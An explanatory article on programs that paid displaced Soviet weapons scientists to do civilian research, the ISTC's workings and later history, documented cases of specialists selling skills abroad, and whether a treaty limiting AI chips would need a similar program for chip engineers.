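# Paying displaced specialists to keep them out of covert weapons programs, and whether a treaty limiting AI chips would need to do the same

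## Why did out-of-work weapons scientists alarm governments in 1991?

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its successor states inherited tens of thousands of people who had designed and built nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles to carry them. The new governments could not pay them properly. The United States, the European Union, Japan and others paid many of these specialists to do civilian research in their own institutes, to give them less reason to sell their skills to a country of concern, meaning a state that outsiders believed to be seeking such weapons. Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea were mentioned most often. *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (Alessi and Lehman 1998) reports that the largest of these efforts, the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, had funded projects involving 21,000 scientists and engineers by mid-1998.

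This history is also relevant to proposals for an international treaty on artificial intelligence. A treaty that capped the computing power available for training AI would reduce demand for the most advanced chips, and so perhaps for the engineers who make them. Whether those engineers would need a program of their own depends partly on what the programs for Soviet weapons scientists were meant to do, and people at the time often confused two different problems.

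### The weapons complex

The Soviet Union devoted about 75 percent of its science resources to the military, according to *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support* (Dezhina and Graham, 2002). Ten closed cities formed the core of the nuclear weapons program, and two of them, Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, housed the weapons laboratories, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (GAO, 1999), a review by the US Congress's audit office. *Nuclear Legacy* (Widener, 2001) estimated that 760,000 people lived in the closed nuclear cities and that 100,000 Russians had access to nuclear weapons information when the Soviet Union broke up.

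The biological program was far smaller and much better hidden. According to Jonathan Tucker's *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999), it employed about 70,000 scientists and technicians. Of these, 40,000 worked for Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, and others worked under the ministries of defense, agriculture and health. By 1987 the complex could have produced 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week if ordered to. The program violated the 1972 Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had joined.

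Estimates of how many of these people were dangerous varied widely. Robert Gates, then director of the CIA, told the Senate in January 1992 that nearly one million former Soviet citizens had a part in producing nuclear weapons, but that only one or two thousand could design them. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup*, which reports those figures, adds an estimate of 3,000 to 5,000 people with experience in making plutonium or enriching uranium. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) gives a later estimate for nuclear, chemical and biological research in Russia together, with a core of 10,000 to 20,000 people and another 40,000 to 50,000 who knew something a hostile government might want. That estimate came from the ISTC itself, which had an interest in the answer. Most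 of the spread comes from definitions, since a bomb designer, a centrifuge technician and a clerk with a security pass could all be counted as working "in nuclear weapons".

### The collapse in pay

At the end of the 1980s, about 97 percent of the money for Soviet science came from the central budget, so scientists had little other funding when that budget collapsed. According to Dezhina and Graham, state spending on civilian science fell from 1.03 percent of Russia's gross national product in 1991 to 0.54 percent in 1992 and 0.28 percent in 1998, while the national product was itself shrinking. By 1998 the number of people working in research and development had fallen to 44 percent of its 1990 level. Scientists' average pay soon ranked tenth among eleven branches of the economy, ahead only of culture and the arts. Defense research, which made up about three-quarters of the research complex,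 also lost its support quickly, because demilitarization was one of the new government's early reforms.

A National Research Council committee that visited Russian institutes in the mid-1990s repeatedly heard that a mid-level researcher earned an estimated $100 a month, often paid months late. Managers at Arzamas-16 told the committee that their state budget had dropped to about a quarter of its pre-1991 level. The Ioffe Institute, a physics institute in St. Petersburg, spent 25 percent of its budget on salaries and 40 to 50 percent on research and equipment in 1991. In 1995 it spent 65 percent on salaries and 5 to 7 percent on research and equipment. Its director thought the total budget had shrunk, in real terms, to a twentieth of its former size, so even a physicist who was paid might have nothing to do research with.

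"Out of work" is therefore a loose description. Arzamas-16 went from about 25,000 staff in the 1980s to about 20,000, a far smaller cut than civilian institutes made, partly because Soviet directors traditionally felt responsible for their employees' welfare and disliked dismissing them. A displaced specialist is someone with rare weapons skills who has lost the job that used them, or most of its pay. The typical one was still employed and could still enter the institute. That may be a greater security risk than unemployment, since an unpaid employee keeps access to documents and materials that a dismissed one loses.

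The old jobs were also unlikely to come back. Russia had close to a million scientists and engineers in 1991, but the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimated, by comparing it with countries of similar wealth, that it could afford only 350,000 to 400,000 researchers and technicians.

### What governments feared

The Soviet state had protected its secrets mainly by controlling people. Travel abroad was a reward for loyalty, and a KGB officer usually accompanied scientific delegations. The state also relied on guards and fences. After 1991 the borders opened, and both guards and scientists often went unpaid.

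American weapons scientists were among the first to worry. They had met their Soviet counterparts in 1988, during a joint experiment on verifying limits on nuclear tests, and heard from them how bad conditions had become. Germany proposed a program of financial support for the scientists in 1991, and by early 1992 Washington, Bonn and Moscow were discussing one. CIA director Robert Gates told the Senate that January that the possible loss of scientists worried the United States more than the loss of weapons or nuclear material did (Zinberg 1995, *The Missing Link*).

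A few thousand out-of-work weapons scientists alarmed governments partly because they could speed up another country's weapons program. In March 1992, Gates told a House panel that Iran was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before 2000 unless it got significant technical help from abroad (Gates 1992, *1992 Congressional Hearings*). A small group of experienced people could supply that help. They know which designs failed and which shortcuts work, so they can save a new program years of mistakes.

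This also makes the danger very hard to measure. Zinberg pointed out that five scientists going to work for Iran or Libya would do the same damage whether 100 or 100,000 emigrated in total. Newspapers most often printed total emigration, which helps predict the future of Russian science but is almost useless for judging the spread of weapons.

Officials disagreed about which skills mattered most. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, argued in *Proliferation and the Former Soviet Union* (1994) that nuclear and missile specialists were the greatest concern because their work had no close civilian equivalent, whereas chemists and biologists could more easily find other jobs. Gates had told Congress in 1992 that he was particularly worried about "bioweaponeers" because, he said, their skills had no civilian counterpart. Both assumed that specialists with fewer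 legitimate job options posed a greater risk, but they disagreed about how easily biological weapons experts could find civilian work.

Others thought the alarm was exaggerated. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza complained in print in 1992 that his colleagues had lost their pay and now had to put up with insults as well. An anonymous American reviewer, whom Zinberg quotes, blamed the talk of brain drain on scientists in both East and West who wanted large subsidies. The suspicion had some basis, since laboratories and aid programs did supply some of the alarming numbers. But a government that waited for proof of a sale would have acted too late, because knowledge, unlike a stolen canister, cannot be recovered. Western officials in 1992 were paying for a precaution with very little idea of how likely such sales were.

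### Three ways for skills to travel

Fear of a "brain drain", the emigration of weapons scientists, shaped the early programs. Governments had some means of detecting emigration in advance, because an emigrant needs a visa, a ticket and usually a place for his family. But a scientist's destination might not reveal which country he was working for. Sergei Karaganov, a Moscow foreign policy expert whom Zinberg interviewed in 1994, remarked that a foreign power wanting weapons secrets could set up a laboratory for a scientist in Switzerland instead of bringing him to its own territory.

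Work done from home is much harder to detect. In 1994 an American from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, on assignment in Moscow, described foreign trade offices that placed nuclear projects with Russian institutes one piece at a time, so a specialist who did one piece might never learn what the rest was for. Tucker used the phrase "moonlighting by modem" for a scientist on a legitimate payroll who helps a foreign weapons project by e-mail or fax. Selling copies of technical documents would work in much the same way. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Nuclear Expertise Being Sold for "Peanuts"* summarized a 1998 article in a Russian weekly about a scientist at the Dubna nuclear research center. The article said the scientist was solving problems by e-mail for the Iranian Academy of Sciences at $300 to $500 each, so one answer paid several months' official salary.

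Skills also spread when foreigners come to learn them. In February 1995 Russia announced that it would sell nuclear power reactors to Iran, and 150 Iranians were due to travel to Russia to study nuclear engineering. Weapons plutonium is hard to extract from the type of reactor Russia was selling, but the students would still learn the basics of the field. Grants to impoverished physicists don't affect deals like this, because the physicists' own government makes the sale.

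### The Nunn-Lugar law

The first American money was mainly for dealing with Soviet weapons. In November 1991 Congress approved a package from Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, which became law on December 12 as part of the *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991*. It let the president take up to $400 million from the existing defense budget to help secure and destroy nuclear, chemical and other weapons. It also allowed up to $100 million more for transporting food, medicine and other humanitarian aid, on the reasoning that hardship might bring antidemocratic forces back to power.

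Congress listed the transfer of "weapons know-how" out of Soviet territory among the dangers. But the program it authorized covered only destroying weapons, moving and guarding them until they were destroyed, and setting up safeguards against their spread. It did not include paying scientists to study something else.

The gap mattered because destroying a warhead does not remove its designer's knowledge. Inspectors can count a warhead, lock it up and eventually watch it being dismantled, which finishes the job, but a specialist needs a wage for as long as the skill stays useful. Disarmament may even add to the difficulty, since a country that stops building bombs has less work for the people who built them. Congress addressed this in October 1992 in the *FY93 National Defense Authorization Act*, which authorized programs to prevent "diversion of weapons-related scientific expertise" to terrorist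 groups or third countries, and science centers to engage weapons experts in nonmilitary work. The act also raised the ceiling on Nunn-Lugar money from $400 million to $800 million.

### Selling skills abroad, and using them in secret at home

Under both laws, the president could release aid only after certifying that the receiving country was committed to complying with its arms control agreements and to forgoing military modernization beyond its legitimate defense needs. These conditions address the risk that the host state, the country where the specialists live and work, might keep employing them on forbidden weapons, which is a separate danger from brain drain.

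The Soviet biological weapons program was a covert program, meaning one that a treaty forbids or a state conceals. For nearly two decades, its scientists worked for their own government, in their own country, on official salaries.

A grant that keeps a bacteriologist in Russia when he might have gone to Tehran addresses the fear that he will sell his skills abroad. It does not stop a Russian ministry from assigning him to weapons work, and a ministry with secret plans would benefit from his staying. A program can therefore keep every specialist at home while the host state cheats, and counting the scientists who stayed would not expose it. The West learned the full size of the Soviet biological weapons program only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

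Preventing sales depends largely on wages, career prospects and border controls, while catching a cheating government takes inspection, intelligence and insiders willing to talk. Paying scientists can help catch cheating in one way, by bringing foreign colleagues into laboratories that used to be closed, but some members of Congress objected that it could also keep a weapons team together at foreign expense.

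### The same question about chips

Developers train large AI models on AI chips, processors built for that purpose and linked by the tens of thousands in data centers. The chips are made in fabs, factories that print circuits with features measured in nanometers (billionths of a meter) onto silicon wafers. The most advanced fabs cost more than ten billion dollars each. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print their finest layers. Because so few companies control the supply, several researchers have proposed a compute-limiting treaty, an international agreement that would cap the computing power used to train AI and enforce the cap partly by controlling chips and fabs.

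Running a fab takes experienced engineers as well as money and machines. Engineers spend years learning why a process that worked last month now ruins wafers, and much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't get from documents alone. Weapons work also depended on tacit knowledge, and not only the famous designers had it. Tucker noted that most staff in the Soviet biological program had no doctorate, yet technicians picked up sensitive knowledge of virulent strains and of the bomblets that would spread them. A country outside the treaty that wanted to make its own advanced chips would have good reason to hire people with equivalent chipmaking skills. A treaty member could also staff an undeclared fab with its own engineers, without recruiting from abroad.

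Chip engineers, however, can also make processors for phones and cars, so by the Office of Technology Assessment's test they should worry governments less than bomb designers did. Negotiators of a chip treaty would have time to plan for job losses, which nobody had in 1991. And it is not obvious that a cap on AI training would displace many engineers, because a fab that can fill its lines with other orders need not close.

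## How did the ISTC pay weapons scientists?

The United States, Germany and Russia proposed the ISTC in February 1992, but the center did not approve its first grants until March 1994, because the Russian parliament held up the agreement that created it.

### From the agreement to the first grants

The European Community soon replaced Germany as a founder, and Japan joined too. The negotiations went quickly until mid-1992, when they were delayed because officials had to translate the text into every official language of the Community. Alessi and Lehman, who both served on the center's governing board, considered that delay damaging. By the time the four parties signed in Moscow on November 27, 1992, President Boris Yeltsin was in a power struggle with the parliament, then called the Supreme Soviet, and deputies were unwilling to approve cooperation with the West.

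The agreement gave the center's staff diplomatic immunity and exempted its money and equipment from taxes and customs duties. It also let each funder choose which projects to pay for, instead of paying into a common pool. As many as five parliamentary committees debated these terms. According to the National Research Council, opponents feared that immunity would let the staff spy without punishment, that the center's currency privileges would cover illegal dealing, and that Russia would lose the rights to its inventions. They also objected that foreign auditors would enter highly sensitive sites.

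The government answered many of these objections in a companion document, the statute, and promised not to change the statute without consulting parliament. Yeltsin dissolved the parliament in the autumn of 1993, before the deputies could ratify the agreement. On December 27 the four parties signed a protocol that let the center operate temporarily, and it officially opened on March 2, 1994. Four years later the new parliament still had not approved the agreement, so the center's position in Russia depended on the goodwill of the president and his ministries.

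During the delay, a small staff led by Glenn Schweitzer of the US National Academy of Sciences had written procedures and prepared proposals, so the first board meeting could approve projects for thousands of scientists. The Russian Ministry of Atomic Energy, whose scientists had the most to gain, lent the staff offices in a Moscow institute. Alain Gerard, who later ran the center, recalled in the ISTC's *Annual Report 1999* that many people at a planning meeting in February 1993 doubted it would ever exist. A year later, many still saw it as a crash program, with $70 million in pledges to keep it running for five years.

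### What the center was for

The agreement's main objective was to give weapons scientists and engineers "opportunities to redirect their talents to peaceful activities", as the National Research Council quotes it. Priority went to people with knowledge of weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them. The founders also hoped the projects would help solve national and international technical problems, support civilian research in fields such as nuclear safety, ease the move to a market economy, and bring former Soviet scientists into the international scientific community.

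The ISTC promised only an "opportunity." When American newspapers suggested in 1995 that the center might be subsidizing Russian weapons work, its officials replied that they had never set out to stop every weapons scientist from doing weapons research at home.

The word "redirect" overstates what the grants could do. The ISTC mostly practiced what specialists call engagement, which means paying people for short civilian projects while they stay in their institutes. Full redirection would have moved them permanently into civilian jobs outside the weapons complex. According to the National Research Council, the founders did not expect a year or two of support to change anyone's career permanently.

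### One project, step by step

In the mid-1990s, physicists at the Arzamas-16 weapons laboratory worked on a laser method for finding leaks in gas pipelines and hoped to sell it to the gas company Gazprom. To get an ISTC grant for work like this, a team first submitted a proposal listing each scientist's name, specialty and experience. The funders needed those details to make sure the center's money would occupy the weapons scientists it was created to support. Few applicants had ever competed for research money, so the center's project managers spent much of their time helping them write proposals.

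Each proposal went first to a Russian government agency, and the ISTC considered it only if the agency approved. The host state had secrets to protect, and foreigners could not enter a closed city without the atomic ministry's permission, so no project there could have worked against the government's wishes. But requiring approval also let the government choose which scientists the foreigners would pay. A ministry that wanted to keep a team on weapons work could refuse to forward its proposal.

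Next, the center's staff checked the science and the number of weapons specialists, and sent the proposal to every government on the board. In Washington the State Department managed three kinds of review:

- Scientists drawn mainly from the US national laboratories, which include the American weapons laboratories, organized a technical review. They also worked out what percentage of the team had a weapons background.
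- Officials from the departments of Defense, Energy and State and from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency judged whether the project fitted US policy on the spread of weapons.
- A further review looked for dual-use problems, meaning results that could serve weapons as well as civilian purposes. Without it, a program meant to slow the spread of weapons might have paid for research that improved them.

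Each proposal came out with a grade and a priority rating, because the funders had less money than good proposals.

The ISTC set no minimum share of weapons specialists, so each funder made its own rule. In 1996 the United States required 60 percent of a project's staff to have weapons-related experience. Alessi and Lehman described a somewhat looser practice two years later. Projects funded by the United States alone needed a majority of weapons scientists, but a smaller share could be enough when other countries split the cost. The center welcomed some civilian scientists because weapons specialists were often moving into fields they did not know well.

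The governing board usually met three times a year and decided by consensus, so one funder could block a project that another was willing to pay for. Representatives of the former Soviet republics took no part in funding decisions, though Russia could stop a project at the start by withholding its approval.

After a project won approval, the center and the institutes signed a contract that set out the work, the tax exemptions and the center's right to inspect. Teams reported every quarter, and effective monitoring required at least one visit a year. In 1996, each project manager already had about 16 projects to monitor, and the National Research Council worried that the staff would soon have too many. In 1999, the center's staff and the member governments made more than 200 technical visits, and auditors checked the finances of more than 150 projects.

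At Arzamas-16 the auditors had to enter classified areas, and some Russian officials there suspected that visitors from countries without nuclear weapons were looking for weapons technology. The deputies had feared much the same thing during the ratification debate.

### Money into personal accounts

The ISTC deposited each scientist's pay directly into that person's bank account. Institutes generally used money from ordinary contracts and grants to pay off back wages, so it rarely raised anyone's salary. By paying individuals, the ISTC could be fairly sure that the weapons designers it was worried about got the money.

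The institute could take only 10 percent for overhead. The Russian side also had to maintain the buildings and cover benefits such as housing and health care, without the income tax that would normally have helped fund them. This made the ISTC an unusually cheap way for a foreign government to employ a Russian scientist.

The payments were small. In 1999 the center paid $22,555,000 for 1,119,079 days of work, or about $20 a day. Still, five days' pay at that rate equaled a mid-level researcher's monthly salary in the mid-1990s. The average participant worked 63 days on ISTC projects in 1999 and earned roughly $1,270 from them.

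### How many people, and for how much?

By July 1998 the center had funded 593 projects worth nearly $175 million at nearly 300 institutes. That is about $8,300 for each of the 21,000 participants over more than four years, and it also had to cover equipment, travel and overhead. In 1999 the center spent more than $45 million, about half of it on direct pay. If the share was similar in earlier years, the average participant had received a little over $4,000 by mid-1998.

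The number of people paid is also a rough measure, because the 1999 figure of 17,815 participants includes anyone the center paid for at least one day. A bomb designer who worked on a project all year counted the same as a technician who helped for a day. Participants averaged 63 days, about a quarter of a working year, whereas institute directors and researchers had told the National Research Council in 1996 that grants covered about half of a scientist's time. Projects that began or ended partway through the year may explain some of the difference. By either estimate, most participants had plenty of time left for their institutes' other work, which at many institutes included weapons.

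By the end of 1999 the center had funded 842 projects worth $230 million. Environmental research received the most money, $50 million, followed by nuclear reactors, physics and biotechnology. One biotechnology project produced a hepatitis A vaccine at Vector, a Siberian virology institute that had been part of the Soviet biological weapons program. By 1999 Vector was the only producer of that vaccine in Russia.

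The United States had contributed $64 million to the ISTC by 1996, the European Union $53.5 million and Japan $17 million. The first $49 million of American money came from the Defense Department's Nunn-Lugar budget. After that, the State Department had to provide the money, and Alessi and Lehman complained that the center was now competing with embassies for funds. American officials planned at the time to stop paying by 2003 because they assumed a market economy would have reduced the danger by then. By 1998 the European Union was paying substantially more each year than the United States.

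From 1997, companies and research organizations could also pay for work through the center and share its tax exemption. Mobil, for example, signed a $330,000 contract for the Chelyabinsk-70 weapons laboratory and two civilian institutes to model the flow of oil through porous rock. By the end of 1999 these partners had contributed nearly $17 million, which was useful but far too little to replace government funding.

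Later totals are harder to trust. EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to JOIN(2015)29* (2015), the text of an official EU proposal, puts the total at almost 3,000 projects and more than €550 million, about half of it from the European Union. In August 2025, a Kazakh government report, *80th ISTC Governing Board Meeting in Tokyo* (2025), gave totals of more than 4,500 projects and 76,000 scientists. Two months later, the center's director, Karina Angelieva, gave totals of 85,000 scientists, more than 4,700 projects and about $1.5 billion in a slide presentation, *Kazakhstan* (2025).

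If both funding totals were right, the center would have more than doubled its lifetime total in the decade after Russia left. That seems unlikely, since funding for projects in Kazakhstan, its new home, was little more than $100 million in those ten years. The two totals probably count different things, and the 2015 figure is safer to use for the period when the ISTC worked in Russia.

### A separate center in Ukraine

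Ukraine was reluctant to join a center based in Moscow. In 1993 it signed its own agreement with the United States, Canada and Sweden to create the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU), in Kyiv. The European Union later took Sweden's place. The STCU's objectives closely followed those of the ISTC, but also included cleaning up after nuclear reactor accidents such as the one at Chernobyl.

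The STCU was much smaller. Its founders had put in $21.5 million by 1996, and its first two rounds of grants supported about 1,000 people. It also had fewer specialists with dangerous knowledge to reach. According to the National Research Council, little nuclear weapons design had taken place in Ukraine, although the country had a large role in the Soviet military aerospace industry. Many Ukrainian institutes had been small parts of organizations run from Moscow, and independence had cut them off from the rest.

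Unlike the ISTC, the STCU had no scientific advisory committee, and apart from its senior managers its staff had little scientific expertise. The staff put much of their effort into teaching Western habits such as peer review and competition for funding. The National Research Council thought this worthwhile but worried that it was crowding out the goal of stopping the spread of weapons.

Ukraine's figures also give a rare measure of how much the host state's approval could delay funding. By May 1996 the STCU had received 346 proposals, but only 128 had passed the Ukrainian security review required before foreign funders could see them. The Kharkiv Institute of Physics and Technology, which had played a significant part in the Soviet weapons program, complained that 29 of the first 49 grants had gone to institutes in Kyiv. Many of Kharkiv's proposals had still been in the security review when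 the board first met. The institutes with the most dangerous knowledge are likely to have the most secrets to check, so a security review can delay payment to the people a program most wants to reach.

### Russia leaves

In 2010 Russia announced that it would leave the ISTC. It wanted more secrecy than the center's rules allowed, and its deputies had objected to foreign auditors as early as 1993. It also needed the money less, because years of economic growth let it pay its scientists much better. A host state may therefore accept foreign inspectors while it is poor and ask them to leave once it recovers, whatever its scientists are working on by then.

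The withdrawal took effect on July 15, 2015. Belarus left around the same time, and the center moved its headquarters from Moscow to Nazarbayev University in Astana, Kazakhstan. The remaining members negotiated a new agreement, which kept the tax exemptions and the funders' right to inspect. The new agreement still provided for training and alternative jobs for people with weapons skills, but its first objective was now to improve international measures against the spread of weapons technology and expertise.

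According to EU Monitor, the center had already been putting more effort into laboratory safety, physical security and scientific networks, and less into finding new work for weapons scientists. After 2015 this change was hard to avoid, because most of the scientists the center was created to help lived in Russia, which was no longer a member.

### The two centers in 2026

The ISTC is still operating, and its board met in Armenia in October 2026. Its members include the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Norway and five former Soviet republics. The ISTC reported that its board approved three Japanese-funded projects in December 2025. One will study how wild cereals adapt to radioactive contamination, and the other two will look for cheaper or cleaner ways to make hydrogen. None of this work requires a background in weapons, so the center now looks more like an ordinary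 sponsor of research than it did in 1994.

The STCU has lost one of its two main funders. On January 7, 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), published in the Federal Register, lists the STCU but not the ISTC. The order describes all 66 as contrary to American interests and gives no separate reason for leaving the STCU.

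Four months earlier, American representatives had attended an STCU board meeting in Moldova that approved $16.2 million for 2025, according to Euromaidan Press in *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center* (2026). Over three decades the center had given more than $470 million to nearly 2,400 projects. By 2026 it was also training emergency workers for chemical, biological and nuclear attacks. Russia's defense ministry had accused it in 2022 of funding biological weapons research for the Pentagon, which the center and Western governments denied. The European Union kept funding the center after the American decision. By then the war had displaced a new group of Ukrainian scientists.

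## Did weapons specialists sell their skills?

Some weapons specialists did sell their skills, but few cases are known and the evidence for most is weak. Missile engineers from the Urals very probably helped North Korea, and a veteran of a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory may have helped Iran. Iranian recruiters approached former bioweapons scientists, and a handful reportedly accepted.

### The missile engineers bound for Pyongyang

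In April 1991, at an academic conference in Beijing, a group of North Koreans approached Anatoly Rubtsov, a physicist who had worked on Soviet missiles. They wanted him to found a research institute in their country and hire Russian engineers for it. Rubtsov later described the offer to reporters, according to *How North Korea Built a Nuclear Arsenal* (Shuster, 2018). On October 15, 1992, Russian authorities stopped about 60 of his recruits at a Moscow airport.

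The group came from Miass, home of the Makeyev design bureau, which designed the Soviet navy's submarine-launched missiles. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted as IOL's *Russian documents show designs similar to North Korean missiles*, describes how the North Koreans chose people from the bureau's whole production line, from fuel specialists to the engineers who designed the nose cone. They offered $1,200 a month, 200 times what some engineers earned at home. The travelers included family members, so fewer than 60 of them may have been engineers. The Post dates the arrests to August 1993, but Tikhonov (2001), in *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex*, gives 1992, as Shuster does. Representatives of the group had apparently visited North Korea beforehand to see the living conditions.

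Georgy Kunadze, a deputy foreign minister at the time of the arrests, told Shuster that the scientists had broken no Russian law, so the government could only reason with them. American, Russian and South Korean intelligence officials later concluded that some of the Makeyev engineers had reached North Korea despite the arrests and had given technical advice. In December 2017 Yuri Solomonov, a prominent Russian missile designer, said in a state newspaper that Russian scientists had worked on the North Korean program in the 1990s.

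There is also physical evidence in the Hwasong-10, a missile North Korea successfully tested in June 2016. It appears to use the same engine as Makeyev's R-27 and many of its design features. The resemblance alone doesn't show that engineers went to North Korea, because drawings can travel without the people who made them, and in 1993 the bureau was also marketing its missiles as satellite launchers with American partners. But the missile supports the officials' conclusions and Solomonov's statement, and no other suspected transfer has as much evidence behind it.

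North Korea took more than twenty years to use the designs. Analysts told the Post that the country had lacked the materials, engineering expertise and machine tools. A sale in the early 1990s could therefore cause harm long after the sellers had retired.

### A laboratory veteran and Iran

In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, reported that an outside expert had given Iran important technical help with its nuclear program. The agency did not name the expert, but other sources identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked for three decades at the Chelyabinsk-70 weapons laboratory, in the city now called Snezhinsk. Danilenko denied helping the program and said his work at the laboratory had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

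Sharon Weiner, a political scientist who discussed the case in The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011), pointed out that the American programs could not have helped Danilenko. They paid people who still worked at their institutes, and he had left his in 1989, two years before the Soviet Union collapsed. Weiner also thought the programs had given too little attention to the internet and to what scientists presented at conferences in places like Iran, because program managers assumed that a scientist who sold his skills would move abroad to do it.

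### Iranian offers to biologists

The clearest case of a willing seller is Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the bioweapons institute at Obolensk, near Moscow. He wrote in his 1995 memoir that in March 1992, desperate for work, he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. In May 1993 he made a similar offer to the president of Kalmykia, a republic within Russia. The offers probably happened, since people rarely invent stories like this about themselves. According to Jonathan Tucker's article in Issues in Science and Technology, neither the embassy nor the president replied.

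Iran was more interested. Tucker cites a December 1998 New York Times article reporting that Iran had offered former bioweapons scientists in Russia, Kazakhstan and Moldova as much as $5,000 a month. The Iranian delegations usually talked about scientific exchanges or business, and were especially interested in genetic engineering and in microbes that destroy crops. Two Russian scientists said the visitors had asked them outright to help make biological weapons. Valeriy Lipkin, deputy director of a Russian institute of bioorganic chemistry, said his institute had turned down an invitation in 1997 to work in Tehran for a while.

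Most of the scientists who were approached refused, but those the newspaper interviewed said that at least five colleagues had gone to Iran. The approaches are fairly well established, since a named official described one made to his own institute. The reports of the departures are secondhand, and those who went to work in Iran may not have worked on weapons.

Other allegations are weaker. In January 1999 the National Council of Resistance, an Iranian opposition group with an interest in embarrassing the government, claimed that an Iranian general had signed up several Russian scientists, some on one-year contracts. The same month a Moscow newspaper reported that the director of a Russian plant disease institute had led a delegation to Tehran and told the Iranians how plant diseases could destroy crops. If the report is true, Iran got this information without anyone having to emigrate from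 Russia.

Reviewers of this evidence have reached somewhat different conclusions. In his thesis, *An Analysis of the Brain Drain Phenomenon* (2002), Shalkovskyi concluded that chemical and biological specialists left Russia for countries of concern only to a very limited degree, and that Iran and Syria hired some of them. He relied on press reports and existing literature, so the thesis is not independent confirmation. Mark Kramer, a Harvard scholar, wrote in a chapter of Sokolski and Riisager's *Beyond Nunn-Lugar* (2002) that no hard evidence had emerged of any Russian scientist going to Iran specifically to work on weapons of mass destruction.

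### Students, and stories nobody confirmed

Iran also sent people to learn. Some of them trained at St. Petersburg's Baltic State Technical University until July 1998, when the Russian government shut their program down, citing national security. Their teachers didn't have to leave their jobs or their city. Parrish and Robinson (2000), in *Efforts to Strengthen Export Controls and Combat Illicit Trafficking and Brain Drain*, called this "brain drain through training" and thought the risk of more such cases was high. The closure shows that the training took place and that Moscow considered it dangerous, but not what knowledge the students took home.

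According to Kramer, newspapers also placed former Soviet weapons scientists in ten countries, including Algeria, Libya, Paraguay and Venezuela, but no credible evidence ever verified the stories. A 1999 report put 2,000 Russian weapons specialists in China, but Kramer thought they were probably advisers who had come with Russia's sales of conventional arms. In mid-2000 there were unconfirmed reports that three experts from a former Soviet republic had joined the Taliban.

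### What the specialists said they would do

Valentin Tikhonov, a Russian sociologist who studies migration, surveyed specialists in five closed nuclear cities, including the two with weapons laboratories, and at three missile enterprises, including the one in Miass. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace commissioned the surveys. Kramer dates them to 1999, gives the sample only as "hundreds" of specialists, and compares the answers with those from similar surveys in 1992.

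In the nuclear cities, more than 62 percent of employees earned less than $50 a month, Tikhonov found. The table sets out other answers.

| | Nuclear cities | Missile enterprises |
|---|---|---|
| Had to take a second job | 58% | 28% |
| Reported worse conditions since 1992 | 89% | 67% |
| Wanted to work abroad, 1992 | 46% | 72% |
| Wanted to work abroad, 1999 | 9% or 14% | 25% |
| Share of those who were actively looking | one-third | one-fifth |
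| Approved of or envied people who had left | 21% | 42% |

Carnegie's summary says 14 percent of the nuclear workers wanted to work abroad, while Kramer says 9 percent. The two figures may come from differently worded questions. By either figure, interest in leaving had fallen steeply since 1992, although most people said they were living worse.

The most alarming result came from the missile enterprises, where 21 percent said they would work in the military complex of another country, though this figure doesn't measure willingness to work for Iran or North Korea specifically. Missile specialists who wanted to work abroad mostly named Western Europe (79 percent) and North America (63 percent). Nuclear specialists also preferred the West, and 59 percent of them ruled out Iraq. Fewer ruled out Iran (24 percent) or North Korea (16 percent), and only 11 percent of the missile specialists who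 hoped to leave ruled out Iran. Not ruling out a country is far from agreeing to go there, but these numbers are still concerning.

Surveys like this can miss people who sold their skills. A resident of a closed city had good reason to be careful when a stranger asked about working for a foreign military. The questions about emigration also could not detect people who sold their knowledge from home. More than half of the nuclear workers had second jobs. Nearly all of those jobs were presumably innocent, but paid work for a foreign client would be easiest to hide as a second job.

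### Why poverty did not produce more sales

Few specialists appear to have sold their skills, although thousands earned less than $50 a month and Iran was reportedly offering a hundred times that. Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005), at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argued that barriers and disincentives kept the number of cases low, and that an account based only on supply and demand leaves these out.

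Attachment to home was probably one of these barriers. Tucker wrote that few Russians wanted to leave family and friends for an alien culture, even for more money. Aleksei Khokhlov, a well-known Russian physicist, turned down repeated offers from Western universities because he could not imagine living outside Russia. People like him who would not move to the West were unlikely to move to North Korea. Patriotism and scruples may explain some of the refusals to work in Iraq, although fear may also have been a reason.

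The security services were another barrier, since they could stop a group at an airport. Russia later tightened limits on foreign travel by people who had handled state secrets. Ukraine's security services have increased their monitoring of former weapons scientists, who could face treason charges for selling their expertise abroad. Most residents of the closed cities also had no foreign contacts and didn't know how to look for a job overseas.

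Some specialists who tried to sell their skills got poor offers, and others got none. Domaradskij, who had run a major bioweapons institute, approached the Chinese embassy and apparently got no answer. An embassy has to consider whether the host country's security service is behind such an approach. An expert is also of little use to a buyer without equipment and trained staff, as North Korea's long delay suggests.

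Money was still a motive for specialists who wanted to work abroad, 85 percent of whom gave economic reasons. When the ruble collapsed in 1998, departures of civilian scientists rose from about 1,000 a year to 1,400. But specialists who needed money usually had better options than a weapons program in Tehran. Kramer cites a study suggesting that in 1992 and 1993 at least five times as many scientists moved into other work inside Russia, especially private business, as went abroad.

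Most of these barriers work against emigration, and they would do little to stop a physicist who answers questions by e-mail from home.

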